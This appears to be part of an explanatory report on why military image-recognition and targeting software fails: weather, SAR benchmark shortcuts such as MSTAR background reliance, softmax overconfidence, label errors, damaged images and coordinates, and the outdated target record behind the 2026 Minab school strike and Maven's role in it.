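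The balanced version of the method lowered accuracy on clean pictures by four or five percentage points. The weather tests did not include a human comparison, and a very low score can still be low after doubling. But the emphasis on shape is promising for snow, which changes the texture of a vehicle and its surroundings more than it changes the shape of a gun barrel.

Combining sensors is the only one of these remedies that adds information. Suppose that in fog a camera finds 50% of the vehicles and a radar finds 60%, and their misses are unrelated. Together they find 80%, because only 20% (0.5 × 0.4) escape both. The user also gets the false alarms from both, unless the software processes the two images jointly. The 2026 review on fog cites evidence that joint processing helps even in weather absent from the training data. It cites similar evidence for using several frames of video, since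 a vehicle hidden in one frame may be visible in the next.

Two practical problems remain for targeting. The radar and the camera may pass overhead an hour apart, and by then the vehicle may have left. The radar may also detect a vehicle without being able to identify it, so identification has to wait for a gap in the cloud.

The easiest adjustment is to change the detection threshold. Fog and cloud lower a detector's scores, so a threshold set in clear weather discards vehicles that the network detected with low scores. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* proposes a separate threshold for each kind of weather, with a statistical limit on the expected share of missed objects and an explicit count of the extra false alarms. Changing the threshold can recover only vehicles that still get some score. It also gives the same software several error rates, so anyone reporting its accuracy would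 have to specify the weather and threshold.

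## Why do high test scores fail to carry over to new places, vehicles and viewing angles?

Recognition software can also fail in clear weather, when the place, the vehicle or the viewing angle differs from those in its training pictures. Maven's reported loss of accuracy between Afghanistan and the Philippines may be an example. The causes are easier to study in radar images, because researchers have tested their programs on the same public collection, MSTAR, for more than 25 years.

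Programs now correctly identify about 99% of the vehicles in the standard MSTAR test. The score is so high partly because the test images closely resemble the training images, and partly because the ground around a vehicle helps programs identify it. On a larger Chinese collection, the best published score falls from 96% to 34% when the vehicles are in surroundings that were not in the training images.

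### The standard MSTAR test

The US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released MSTAR in the late 1990s. The usual test covers ten vehicles: two tanks (T-62 and T-72), the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, three lighter armoured vehicles (BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a self-propelled howitzer, an anti-aircraft gun, a lorry and a bulldozer. Programs train on 3,671 pictures taken with the radar looking 17 degrees below the horizontal (its depression angle) and are tested on 3,203 pictures taken at 15 degrees.

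Those two degrees change the pictures very little. A vehicle 2.2 metres high casts a radar shadow 7.2 metres long at 17 degrees and 8.2 metres long at 15 degrees. At 45 degrees, the shadow is only 2.2 metres long. The training pictures also show each vehicle from all sides, with one picture for every 1.2 to 1.6 degrees of rotation on average. So almost every test picture closely matches a training picture of the same individual vehicle, turned by about a degree. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds that most of the public pictures come from one location. A program could do well on this test by finding the most similar training picture, which is much easier than recognising any T-72 anywhere.

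Even a small increase in variety lowers the scores. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared results from a version of the test with one BMP-2 and one T-72 against a version with three of each. The average accuracy was 99.1% for the first and 96.5% for the second, so the error rate was almost four times as high, although the programs had trained on all six vehicles. (The two averages cover different sets of programs.)

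A high average can also hide low accuracy on particular vehicles. In *Discriminative Models for Robust Image Classification* (Srinivas, 2013), a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, was tested on the ten vehicles. It recognised the bulldozer in 98% of its pictures but the BRDM-2 in only 79%, most often mistaking it for a BTR-70.

### Extended operating conditions

Researchers call the test at 15 degrees the standard operating condition. In an extended operating condition, the test pictures differ more from the training pictures. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 33 such tests on MSTAR, which makes it hard to compare developers' results.

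The most common test changes the viewing angle. Programs train on the howitzer, the BRDM-2 and the anti-aircraft gun at 17 degrees, then have to tell the same three apart at steeper angles. In the survey, their accuracy averaged 98.2% at 30 degrees and 76.3% at 45 degrees, where individual programs ranged from 36% to 92%. Guessing among three vehicles would be right a third of the time, so the weakest program did hardly better than chance. Corrected for guessing, the 76.3% average becomes 64%.

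Another test uses variants of the same vehicle. One T-72 may carry fuel drums or extra blocks of armour that another lacks, which changes the radar echo. In Srinivas's version, the programs trained on four types of vehicle and then had to identify the vehicle in 2,710 pictures, all of them showing one of five T-72s. A program that called everything a T-72 would have scored 100%. Because the test measures recall for only one type of tank, a high score is reassuring only if the program doesn't also call other vehicles T-72s.

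Testers usually simulate partial concealment by blanking out 10 to 50% of the vehicle in an existing picture. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf report that most kinds of program performed well on these pictures, and that most also stayed at around 95% when testers made the pictures coarser. But Liu and colleagues point out that real concealment looks different. A building's radar shadow can weaken a vehicle's echoes, and a nearby tree can add its own echoes to them. A good score on blanked pictures is therefore weak evidence that a program will recognise a tank parked under trees.

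### Naming a vehicle from the grass around it

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, removed the vehicles from MSTAR by blanking the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128 by 128 picture, which left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A modern network trained and tested on the frames alone named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

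Most of the information must come from the ground, although the end of a long shadow could stick out of the blank square. Heiligers and Huizing got 77.0% from shadows alone in a 2018 study that Shaya summarises. But enlarging the square from 64 to 96 pixels, which hides much more of any shadow, lowered Shaya's result by less than two points.

The same network scored 98.5% when only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings were visible. So the ground isn't necessary for a high score, but a network trained on whole pictures may still rely on it. Belloni and colleagues tested this by removing the ground from the pictures given to a network already trained on whole ones. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as when the vehicle was hidden (27%). Some of that drop may have come from the blank areas, since the training pictures had none. Geng and colleagues replaced the ground with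 different ground, and accuracy still fell to between 50 and 60%.

In 2004, Schumacher and Rosenbach warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) attributes the poor carry-over to networks overfitting to the texture of the ground and its brightness relative to the vehicle. The training and test pictures share backgrounds, which normally hides the error. Each vehicle may have stood on its own patch of grass for both sets of pictures, but the collection details that might confirm this are not public.

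In an old story about the same kind of mistake, an army trains a neural network to tell photographs with tanks from photographs without them. It works perfectly in the laboratory and fails outside. The network has learned to recognise the weather, because the photographer took all the tank pictures on cloudy days and all the others on sunny days.

Versions of the story differ on the country, the decade and even the clue that gave away the answer, which is sometimes the time of day. They usually omit the researchers' names and any publication, so it is safer to treat the story as a parable than as history. The MSTAR images show the same problem, and anyone can download them and repeat the tests.

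### Forty vehicles in five places

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR. They used a radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian car, bus, lorry and special vehicle in a city, at a factory, in woodland, on sandstone and on bare soil. The work took nearly two years. The collection has 194,324 images, but Shaya notes that this total counts each image twice, once in each of two map projections.

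The table shows the share of vehicles that programs identified correctly when test conditions differed from training conditions in various ways. ConvNeXt is a general-purpose network first trained on ordinary photographs. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| Change between training and test | Best of ten programs | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|
| None (random split of all pictures) | 96.4% | 96.0% |
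| Different radar band | 89.2% | 88.4% |
| Different polarisation (direction in which the radio waves vibrate) | 84.6% | 83.1% |
| Depression angle from 15 to 30 degrees | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Depression angle from 15 to 45 degrees | 45.1% | 45.1% |
| Depression angle from 15 to 60 degrees | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| From one sixth of the way round the vehicle to the other sides | 29.0% | 21.1% |
| From open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% | 16.5% |

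Changing the radar's settings lowers accuracy much less than changing the place or the viewing angle. But the radars for both bands flew on the same kind of drone and produced equally sharp images. Moving from a drone to a satellite would be a bigger change, which Liu and colleagues left for later work.

The programs had fewer training pictures in the harder tests, but this explains only a small part of the fall to 34%. They had 19,584 in the test with new scenes, compared with 68,091 for the random split. However, the best program scored 85.2% in another test with 50 types of vehicle, similar conditions and only 18,071 training pictures.

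For unfamiliar sides of a vehicle, the best score was 46.7% for views that roughly mirror the training views, and between 20 and 34% for the rest. Most vehicles look similar from the left and the right, so training on one side helps a program somewhat with the other, but much less with the back.

### Why a new scene does so much damage

Shaya repeated the masking experiment on ATRNet-STAR with a version of ConvNeXt. Shaya trained the network on images from the sandstone and bare soil scenes, then tested it separately on new images from those scenes and on images from the city, factory and woodland.

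| What the network could see | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle and its immediate surroundings | 94.7% | 30.8% |

Seeing the distant ground improves accuracy in familiar scenes but reduces it in new ones, where hiding that ground raised accuracy by eight points to 30.8%. This is still 64 points below the score for the same kind of picture in familiar scenes, so reliance on distant ground can't be the main cause of the drop.

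Part of the remaining loss could come from ground that the mask left visible. The visible square was 80 pixels wide, while a typical box around a vehicle measured 45 by 45, so about two thirds of the square showed something other than the vehicle. Nearby trees and buildings also change the vehicle's echoes. Training on vehicles cut out along their outlines would remove the visible ground but would not correct the changed echoes.

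A network that has seen more radar images doesn't necessarily do better. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, which had learned general features from about 180,000 radar images before training on these vehicles. On MSTAR it matched ConvNeXt exactly, at 99.1%. With the vehicles removed it scored 79.2%, six points more than ConvNeXt, so it had picked up more from the ground. In the new scenes it scored only 16.8% on whole pictures. (Liu and colleagues, who trained both networks differently, found SARATR-X slightly ahead in new scenes, so it would be unwise to conclude that either is better.)

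### Missing angles

To isolate the effect of viewing angle, Shaya trained the network on 230 pictures of each vehicle type, regardless of the mix of angles. Accuracy was mostly between 70 and 90% at the angles used in training, but averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Spreading the same number of training pictures over more angles didn't help. In a test at 45 degrees, training only on pictures taken at 30 degrees gave a score of 71.0%, and training on a mix of 30 and 60 degrees gave 71.3%. A mix of 15 and 30 degrees lowered the score to 63.9%, because the 15-degree pictures replaced more useful ones taken at 30 degrees.

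More training pictures from a single angle may help only when the gap between the training and test angles is small. Liu and colleagues trained on about 600 pictures per type at 15 degrees and scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, compared with Shaya's 54.6%. At 60 degrees they scored 21.3%, no better than Shaya's 22.4%. The two groups used different training settings, so the comparison is rough.

These losses are far larger than those on MSTAR, where the average program still scored 98% with a 13-degree gap. That test had three quite different military vehicles, while this one has 40 types, many of them similar cars and lorries. Soldiers also did better once lookalike tanks were removed, so a result for one set of vehicles can't be applied to another.

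Armed forces will usually have gaps in their libraries of reference pictures. They may have many overhead pictures of a common lorry but none of a new missile launcher. Shaya simulated this by giving the network pictures of 30 types at both a shallow and a steep angle, and pictures of another ten at the shallow angle only. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified the ten incomplete types 9.0% of the time at the steep angle. The figure was 22.4% when no type had pictures at that angle, so adding steep-angle pictures of the other 30 types made the results worse for the ten without them.

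The network probably learned to treat a steep view as a sign that the answer was one of the 30 complete types, because every steep picture in training showed one of them. It mislabeled 89.5% of the pictures of incomplete types as complete types. A user would have had little warning, because the network named the complete types correctly 69% of the time.

### The Air Force test of 2021

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described a similar failure in an experimental target recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, which Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) included in its news list of 13 December.

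The program's first data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. A second sensor then supplied data on several missiles viewed from nearly overhead. On this second set, the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but it was confident that it was right 90% of the time. This confidence worried him more than the low accuracy. He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software.

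Later accounts have altered the story. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* changes the missile to a surface-to-air missile. *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, from UNDEF, Argentina's defence university, gives 90% as the program's accuracy in good conditions, but that figure was the program's confidence in the failed test. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for good conditions. Military Times describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson was talking about a test.

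The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result can't show how much each one mattered. Defense One also doesn't report the number of images, the type of sensor or how answers were scored. If the program was in effect trained to mark only one missile per picture, it might have found one in four and missed the rest, which would also give 25%. Simpson's phrase "confidently wrong" suggests that it gave false answers too. The result isn't surprising, because going from an oblique view to a nearly vertical one is a large change, and the radar programs lost most of their accuracy over a gap of 45 degrees.

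### Why confidence stays high

If a program is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. In Simpson's test, only about 25 of every 100 such answers were right.

The usual way of calculating confidence allows this to happen. A network gives each name it knows a raw score z, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

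confidence in name i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_n)).

Suppose a network knows three vehicles and gives them scores of 5, 2 and 1 for a picture. Its confidence in the first is 94%. If an unfamiliar view makes the picture a worse match for all three, and every score drops by four, to 1, −2 and −3, the confidence is still 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between the scores. It measures how much better one known vehicle fits than the others, even when the best fit is very poor. In practice an unfamiliar picture changes the scores unevenly, and confidence may fall somewhat, but not necessarily enough to reflect the poor match.

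Developers can correct overconfidence by dividing all the scores by a fixed number. Dividing scores of 5, 2 and 1 by three lowers the confidence from 94% to 61% without changing the answer. Developers choose the number by comparing confidence with accuracy on pictures kept back from training. If those pictures come from the same places and angles as the training set, the correction is right only for those places and angles. Shaya's network was right 97% of the time on kept-back pictures from familiar scenes. Calibrating it on those pictures would have set its average confidence close to 97%, but it was right 23% of the time in the new scenes.

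Raising the confidence threshold works only if right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Simpson gave a single figure for all answers, so we can't tell whether a stricter threshold would have saved the Air Force's program.

Shaya suggests a check that doesn't use the network's confidence. (Shaya describes the wrong answers in the library experiment as confident, but counted only the names the network gave, not its confidence scores.) The system normally knows the angle of each new picture, so it can look up the nearest angle in its library for every type of vehicle. If the gap between the two angles is large for any plausible type, an analyst decides. This seems a sensible precaution and doesn't require a better network, but it would not detect unfamiliar ground or a type of vehicle that isn't in the library.

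### Artificial training pictures

Defense One points out that it is harder to collect more pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles than of pedestrians, which carmakers can photograph by sending out a car. Researchers therefore increasingly generate training pictures by computer. This is especially attractive for filling gaps in viewing angle, because a developer who has a three-dimensional model of a launcher can calculate with little effort how it would look from directly above.

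Simulated images still differ from real ones in the background, the grainy speckle and the way the vehicle scatters radar waves, according to Liu and colleagues. Scattering is hard to simulate because the waves are only about three centimetres long, so hatches, brackets and tools on the hull all affect the echo. Someone modelling an enemy vehicle may have to guess many of these details from a few photographs. IRIS-SAR, a simulated collection of 63,900 images of 355 types of aircraft, ship and vehicle, includes noise and shadows but not concealment by complicated surroundings.

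Artificial pictures can also introduce new shortcuts. The SAMPLE collection pairs simulated pictures with real ones of MSTAR vehicles, and Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf warn that it may have the same background problem as MSTAR. If all the training pictures of a rare launcher are simulated and all those of lorries are real, a network can learn to tell simulated pictures from real ones instead of launchers from lorries. It would then score very well in training but label real launchers as lorries. A developer can reduce this risk by simulating the lorries as well, but only a test on real pictures of the launcher would show whether the training had worked.

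### People in unfamiliar conditions

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Shaya asked people to name the same radar images, so their results can't show whether an analyst would lose less accuracy than a machine. Psychologists have found that people, too, are slower and make more mistakes when they see a newly learned object from an angle they haven't studied. The soldiers in the US Army's identification experiments trained with pictures from 12 angles around each vehicle, so their scores don't measure how well they would handle a new view.

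O'Connor's tests without fuel drums suggest that added equipment can also affect how people recognise vehicles. Someone who has learned to recognise a tank by its drums may well hesitate when the crew has removed them.

The Missouri search for missile sites comes closest to a direct comparison of people and a machine in a new place, since the students and the network both searched a region they had not trained on. The two found about the same number of sites. But the region was in the same country as the training examples, and the satellite pictures were of the same kind, so the change was mild compared with going from open ground to a city.

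An analyst can call a vehicle a "possible" T-72 and ask for another picture. Analysts also deliberately use the surroundings, because a vehicle beside a known barracks is more likely to be military. This reasoning is sound as long as the enemy keeps to its habits. In a new country, an analyst's expectations about where tanks belong could be as misleading as the grass in MSTAR.

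## What do wrong labels, damaged images and outdated records do to the result?

Scattered labelling mistakes in the training pictures usually do little harm, but mistakes that follow a pattern teach recognition software to repeat them. Wrong labels in a test can make the better performer look worse. A damaged picture may hide the target, and a wrong coordinate puts a correctly identified target in the wrong place. An old record seems to have been the main fault when American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. The record still listed the building as part of a military compound.

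### Wrong labels in training

Suppose annotators mislabel 20% of the pictures in a collection of tanks and lorries, at random. Of the pictures that show tanks, 80% still have the label "tank". A network that learns the most common name for what it sees will call them all tanks, so it ends up more accurate than its own training labels. With two classes and plenty of pictures, this works up to an error rate of just under 50%. With K classes and mistakes spread evenly among them, the right name stays the most common one as long as the error rate is below

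(K − 1) / K,

which is 90% for the ten vehicles in MSTAR.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) came close to this limit in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained a network on pictures of handwritten digits, adding 100 random labels for every correct one, and it still identified more than 90% of new digits correctly. About ten of every 100 random labels are right by chance, so the right label appeared about 11 times and each wrong label about ten times, and this small surplus was enough. Digits are much easier to recognize than vehicles, though, and the researchers had tens of thousands of them.

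Random labelling errors mainly increase the number of pictures a developer needs. With two classes and an error rate e, a model needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pictures to learn equally well. That is 1.2 times as many at 5% error, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. Developers can usually find more pictures of lorries, but if they have only 50 pictures of a new missile launcher, a 40% error rate makes those about as useful as two correctly labelled ones.

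A large network can also memorise wrong labels. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave random labels to 50,000 small photographs. Standard networks learned every label, although there was no pattern to find. A perfect score on the training photographs is therefore no evidence that the labels are right.

Random errors also lower the network's confidence scores. If 20% of the "tank" labels are wrong and the network doesn't memorise them, its score for an obvious tank will tend towards 0.8. A threshold of 0.9 would then exclude nearly all tanks, even though the network recognises them.

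Systematic labelling errors are worse than random ones because adding more pictures doesn't correct them. If annotators label every front view of a BTR-70 as a BTR-60 because the two look alike from that angle, more pictures labelled the same way only reinforce the error. Even if such errors affected only 2% of all labels, the network would misidentify nearly every front view of a BTR-70. Maven's early failure to tell an intact tank from one without a turret could have come from a labelling rule that gave both the same name, though no public account gives this as the cause.

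An annotator can't easily correct a wrong label by looking at a radar image, so MSTAR's labels depend on the collection records. If someone had swapped the entries for two vehicles in those records, every picture of both would have the wrong label. Programs would still score 99%, because the test pictures would have the same swapped labels as the training pictures.

Developers who work with overhead images often take labels from existing maps. *Learning to Label Aerial Images from Noisy Data* (Mnih and Hinton, 2012) describes how these maps can leave out objects that are visible in the picture or show them slightly out of place. Changing the training method to tolerate both faults improved the results a great deal. Omissions matter because a detector is trained to treat everything outside the marked boxes as background. Skipping vehicles at random lowers the detector's confidence scores,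 but if annotators always overlook vehicles under trees, the detector learns to ignore them there.

A second annotator will catch most random errors. If two people each mislabel 5% of the pictures independently, they disagree on 9.5%, which a third person can settle, and make the same mistake on only 0.25%. Labelling everything twice is slow, and for GATR's wells it would have taken about another 404 hours. It also does not catch systematic errors, because two annotators with the same bad instructions will agree on the wrong label.

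### Wrong labels in the test

When the test labels contain errors, a program loses points for right answers and occasionally gains them for wrong ones. Suppose there are two classes, the program's true accuracy is a, and a share e of the labels is wrong at random. The program's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

If a system's true accuracy is 95% and 5% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.9025 + 0.0025, or 90.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other scores, including the 84% and 60% from Bloomberg's comparison, treated here as true accuracies in a two-class test.

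| True accuracy | Measured with 5% label errors | Measured with 20% label errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 77.0% |
| 84% | 80.6% | 70.4% |
| 60% | 59.0% | 56.0% |

Random label errors bring the scores closer together but don't change their ranking. A tester who knows the error rate e can recover the true accuracy, which is (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e). With many classes, a wrong answer will rarely match a wrong label, so the second term of the first formula nearly disappears.

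Wrong labels can reverse the ranking of machine and analyst when one of them makes the same mistakes as the labellers. Suppose that 50 labels out of 1,000 are wrong. A perfect machine differs from all 50 and scores 95%. An analyst who was trained by the labellers and repeats all their mistakes scores 100%, although his true accuracy is 95%. An analyst who shares only some of their mistakes also benefits. If he makes 80 mistakes, 40 of them the same as the labellers', his true accuracy is 92%, but he scores 95%, the same as the perfect machine.

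Wrong labels can also favour the machine. If one team labels both the training and the test pictures, the network can learn the team's habits, including its mistakes, and an outside analyst who identifies a target correctly is then marked wrong. A comparison of people and software should therefore report who made the labels and whether either side learned from them.

Label errors distort test results most when targets are rare, because even a small error rate can add as many false targets as there are real ones. In a set of 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show tanks, randomly mislabeling 1% would on average remove the label from one tank and add it to 99 other pictures. The ground truth would then list 198 tanks, half of them false. A program that identified every picture correctly would find only 99 of the 198, so its measured recall would be 50%, although its measured precision would still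 be 99%.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked ten widely used test sets and estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. For ImageNet, the figure was about 6%. They used a program to flag suspicious labels and paid people to check them, which confirmed about half as errors. They also found that larger networks were more likely than smaller ones to reproduce the labelling mistakes. On a test set with somewhat more mistakes than ImageNet's, a 50-layer network would score higher than an 18-layer one, even though the 18-layer network scores higher on the corrected labels.

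These collections contain everyday pictures, text and sound, so the 3.3% is only a rough guide for military imagery. The Missouri search for missile sites gives one figure for overhead images. The public list omitted two of the 16 sites, or one in eight. If Marcum and colleagues had trusted the list, they would have counted at least one of the best student's 15 correct finds as a false alarm.

Wrong outlines also affect a detector's score, mostly for small objects. If an annotator draws a box two pixels too far to the right and two pixels too low around a vehicle ten pixels square, a perfect detection overlaps the annotator's box by only 0.47 and counts as both a miss and a false alarm. Around a vehicle 100 pixels square, the same error gives an overlap of 0.92, and the detection counts as a hit. Part of a detector's low score on small vehicles may therefore come from errors in the annotators'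 boxes.

A human check works well here, even if it covers only part of the test set. If a careful reviewer examines 400 labels chosen at random and finds 20 errors, the true error rate is probably between 3 and 8%. The reviewer should also look at every picture where the analyst and the program agree with each other but not with the label. For systematic errors, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the picture, such as the serial numbers in MSTAR or the recorded positions of vehicles in an exercise.

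### Damaged pictures and wrong coordinates

Compression makes picture files smaller by discarding fine detail. The common JPEG format divides a picture into blocks of eight by eight pixels and simplifies each one. In a satellite image with half-metre pixels, a lorry is about 16 pixels long and five wide, so it covers only a few blocks. Dodge and Karam reported in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) that networks tolerated JPEG compression down to a very low quality, much better than they tolerated blur or noise. But their photographs showed large objects, which keep their shape when fine detail is lost. A lorry of about 80 pixels has little detail to lose, so the finding may not apply to it.

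Video can also lose frames. To save bandwidth, most formats send a complete picture only occasionally and send just the changes in between. If the link fails for a moment, the damage can stay on the screen until the next complete picture, perhaps two seconds later. A lorry at 60 km/h travels 33 metres in that time. If the vehicles in a convoy are about that far apart, the second lorry is now where the first one was, and a tracking program may give it the first one's label. If the first was a rocket launcher and the second carries food, the program would then track the food lorry as a launcher, even though it had identified the launcher correctly.

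Sensors also develop faults. Some pixels stop responding, and when the pixels in a thermal camera drift apart in sensitivity, stripes appear across the image. People notice stripes and grey blocks at once and ask for another picture. A network does not flag these faults unless its developers add a quality check, and it may not have been trained on pictures that contain them.

Coordinates can be wrong even when the picture looks perfect. A mistake in the third decimal place of a latitude moves a point by at least 111 metres, which is enough to move it from a barracks to the building next door. Small errors in a drone's recorded pointing angle cause position errors that grow with distance. If the camera is aimed at something five kilometres away, a one-degree error in direction moves the recorded position 87 metres sideways. If the camera is looking down at ten degrees, a one-degree error in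 tilt moves it about half a kilometre along the ground.

Wrong times cause similar errors in locating anything that moves. Iran's clocks are three and a half hours ahead of universal time. If one system records local time and another reads it as universal time, a picture can seem three and a half hours newer than it is, and a lorry travelling at 40 km/h could by then be 140 kilometres away. An analyst can't spot a wrong position or time just by looking at the picture, but can find a wrong position by comparing the picture with a map or an older picture of the place, and can roughly check the time from the length of the shadows. A program can do both checks faster than a person if someone has built them into the system.

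An enemy can also deliberately cause errors by using decoy weapons, or by camouflaging real ones or otherwise changing their appearance. Matviyuk, quoted in Military Times on Ukraine's experience with drones, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because "they are all still camouflaged", but he gives no test results. Accuracy figures from cooperative vehicles in a field don't cover this problem, since nobody was trying to deceive the sensor. An analyst may catch a decoy by noticing that it never moves or that nobody supplies it, but a good decoy will fool people too. A change in appearance may mislead the machine but not the analyst, or the reverse.

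### The school in Minab

The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) is the fullest public account of the Minab strike. It is based on officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg. Two Tomahawk missiles hit the two-storey school and its grounds and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two other counts. Amnesty International reported 156 dead, including 120 children, and Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed.

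The building had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. The New York Times (2026) found in satellite images that a fence separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field and brightly painted walls appeared. Even so, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets, passed the building to US Central Command (Centcom) with a code that marked it as military.

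An analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, the officials told Bloomberg, but in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting. Two accounts of a CNN report from July differ on who or what found the changes. Straight Arrow News credits an analyst, whereas *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) credits a surveillance tool. Either way, the images were read correctly, but the targeting record stayed the same.

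Recognition accuracy therefore has little bearing on this case. A detector shown a picture of the site in 2026 could have correctly located the school and labeled it "building", which would still be consistent with a record listing it as a Guard facility. Military Times mentions the strike right after Maven's 60% score for naming objects, but no published account attributes the strike to software that misread a picture.

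Errors in target records add up as the records age. Suppose that one military site in 1,000 turns into a school, a clinic or housing each year (an invented rate). After ten years, about 1% of the records would be wrong in this way, so a list of 1,000 targets would contain about ten such places. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CNN's sources, cited by Aydogan, said much of the intelligence for the opening targets was more than ten years old. Analysts had updated the records for mobile and more threatening targets first, which made military sense but left fixed sites like the one in Minab largely unchecked.

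### What part AI played

Within three weeks of the strike, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that human analysts had failed to notice the changes or to get them into the database. His sources were former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. He also argued that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. That is plausible, but it assumes that someone would have asked for the search. By his account, reviewers look over fixed targets one or two days before a strike and, if they notice something odd, send them for automatic comparison with older images. A reviewer who sees only a recent picture and an old description may notice nothing odd and so not send the target for comparison.

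Officials who spoke to Bloomberg described a larger role for AI, though not in target recognition. Staff entered the site in the Maven Smart System while it was still classified as a Guard facility, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The officials said some Centcom staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information. It's not clear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

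CNN's sources gave a different account, in which the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings that some records were outdated, but senior commanders set them aside to move faster. Both accounts may be true. The warnings could have been in one system while the staff who expected them were looking at another, or the commanders who overrode them and the staff who relied on Maven could have been different people. If the warnings existed, software caught this kind of fault and people dismissed it, which is the opposite of the usual worry about machines. Straight Arrow News writes that the warnings covered the intelligence about the school site, and two of CNN's sources said the commanders' decision to go ahead contributed directly to the strike.

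The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows that AI chose the school as a target by itself. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, told an audience in India that he believes a human made the decision, and said only that AI had helped with targeting, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*. No one has confirmed how Maven ranked the site, what its users saw on the screen, or whether anyone would have checked the record given more time.

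Outdated target records were a problem long before this software. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, partly because military databases still listed it at the address it had left three years earlier.

### Would a human check have caught it?

Several people normally look at a target before a strike, including intelligence analysts, lawyers and commanders, but their checks aren't independent if they all read the same record. Five independent reviewers who each caught 80% of bad records would together miss only about three in 10,000. But if the shared record says a building is a Guard facility, a lawyer can judge whether attacking such a facility is lawful, while neither that lawyer nor four more could see from the record that the building is now a school.

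A new check of the site could well have caught the error. The walls, entrances and play markings were visible from above, and Albergotti notes that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. If each check took half an hour, which is a guess, 1,000 sites would need 500 hours, or ten hours each from 50 analysts. That is a lot of work for the last days before a war, but not much when spread over the years in which the records became outdated.

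The Pentagon also had teams to look for civilians near targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of them, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. None of the teams reviewed the Minab site, the officials told Bloomberg, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners chose not to involve them. Such reviews had become routine but were not compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised questions about this site.

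Since the strike, Palantir has added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed, according to a person familiar with the matter. The functions have already caught some anomalies, the person said. To judge how well they work, an outsider would need to know how many bad records they miss and how many good ones they wrongly flag. If false warnings are frequent, planners in a hurry may dismiss true ones too.

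### The state of the investigation

In March, a preliminary military inquiry found that the United States was responsible for the strike and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. In a Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), two sources confirmed that the initial findings pointed to an American strike. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using such old intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, that this went beyond negligence, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

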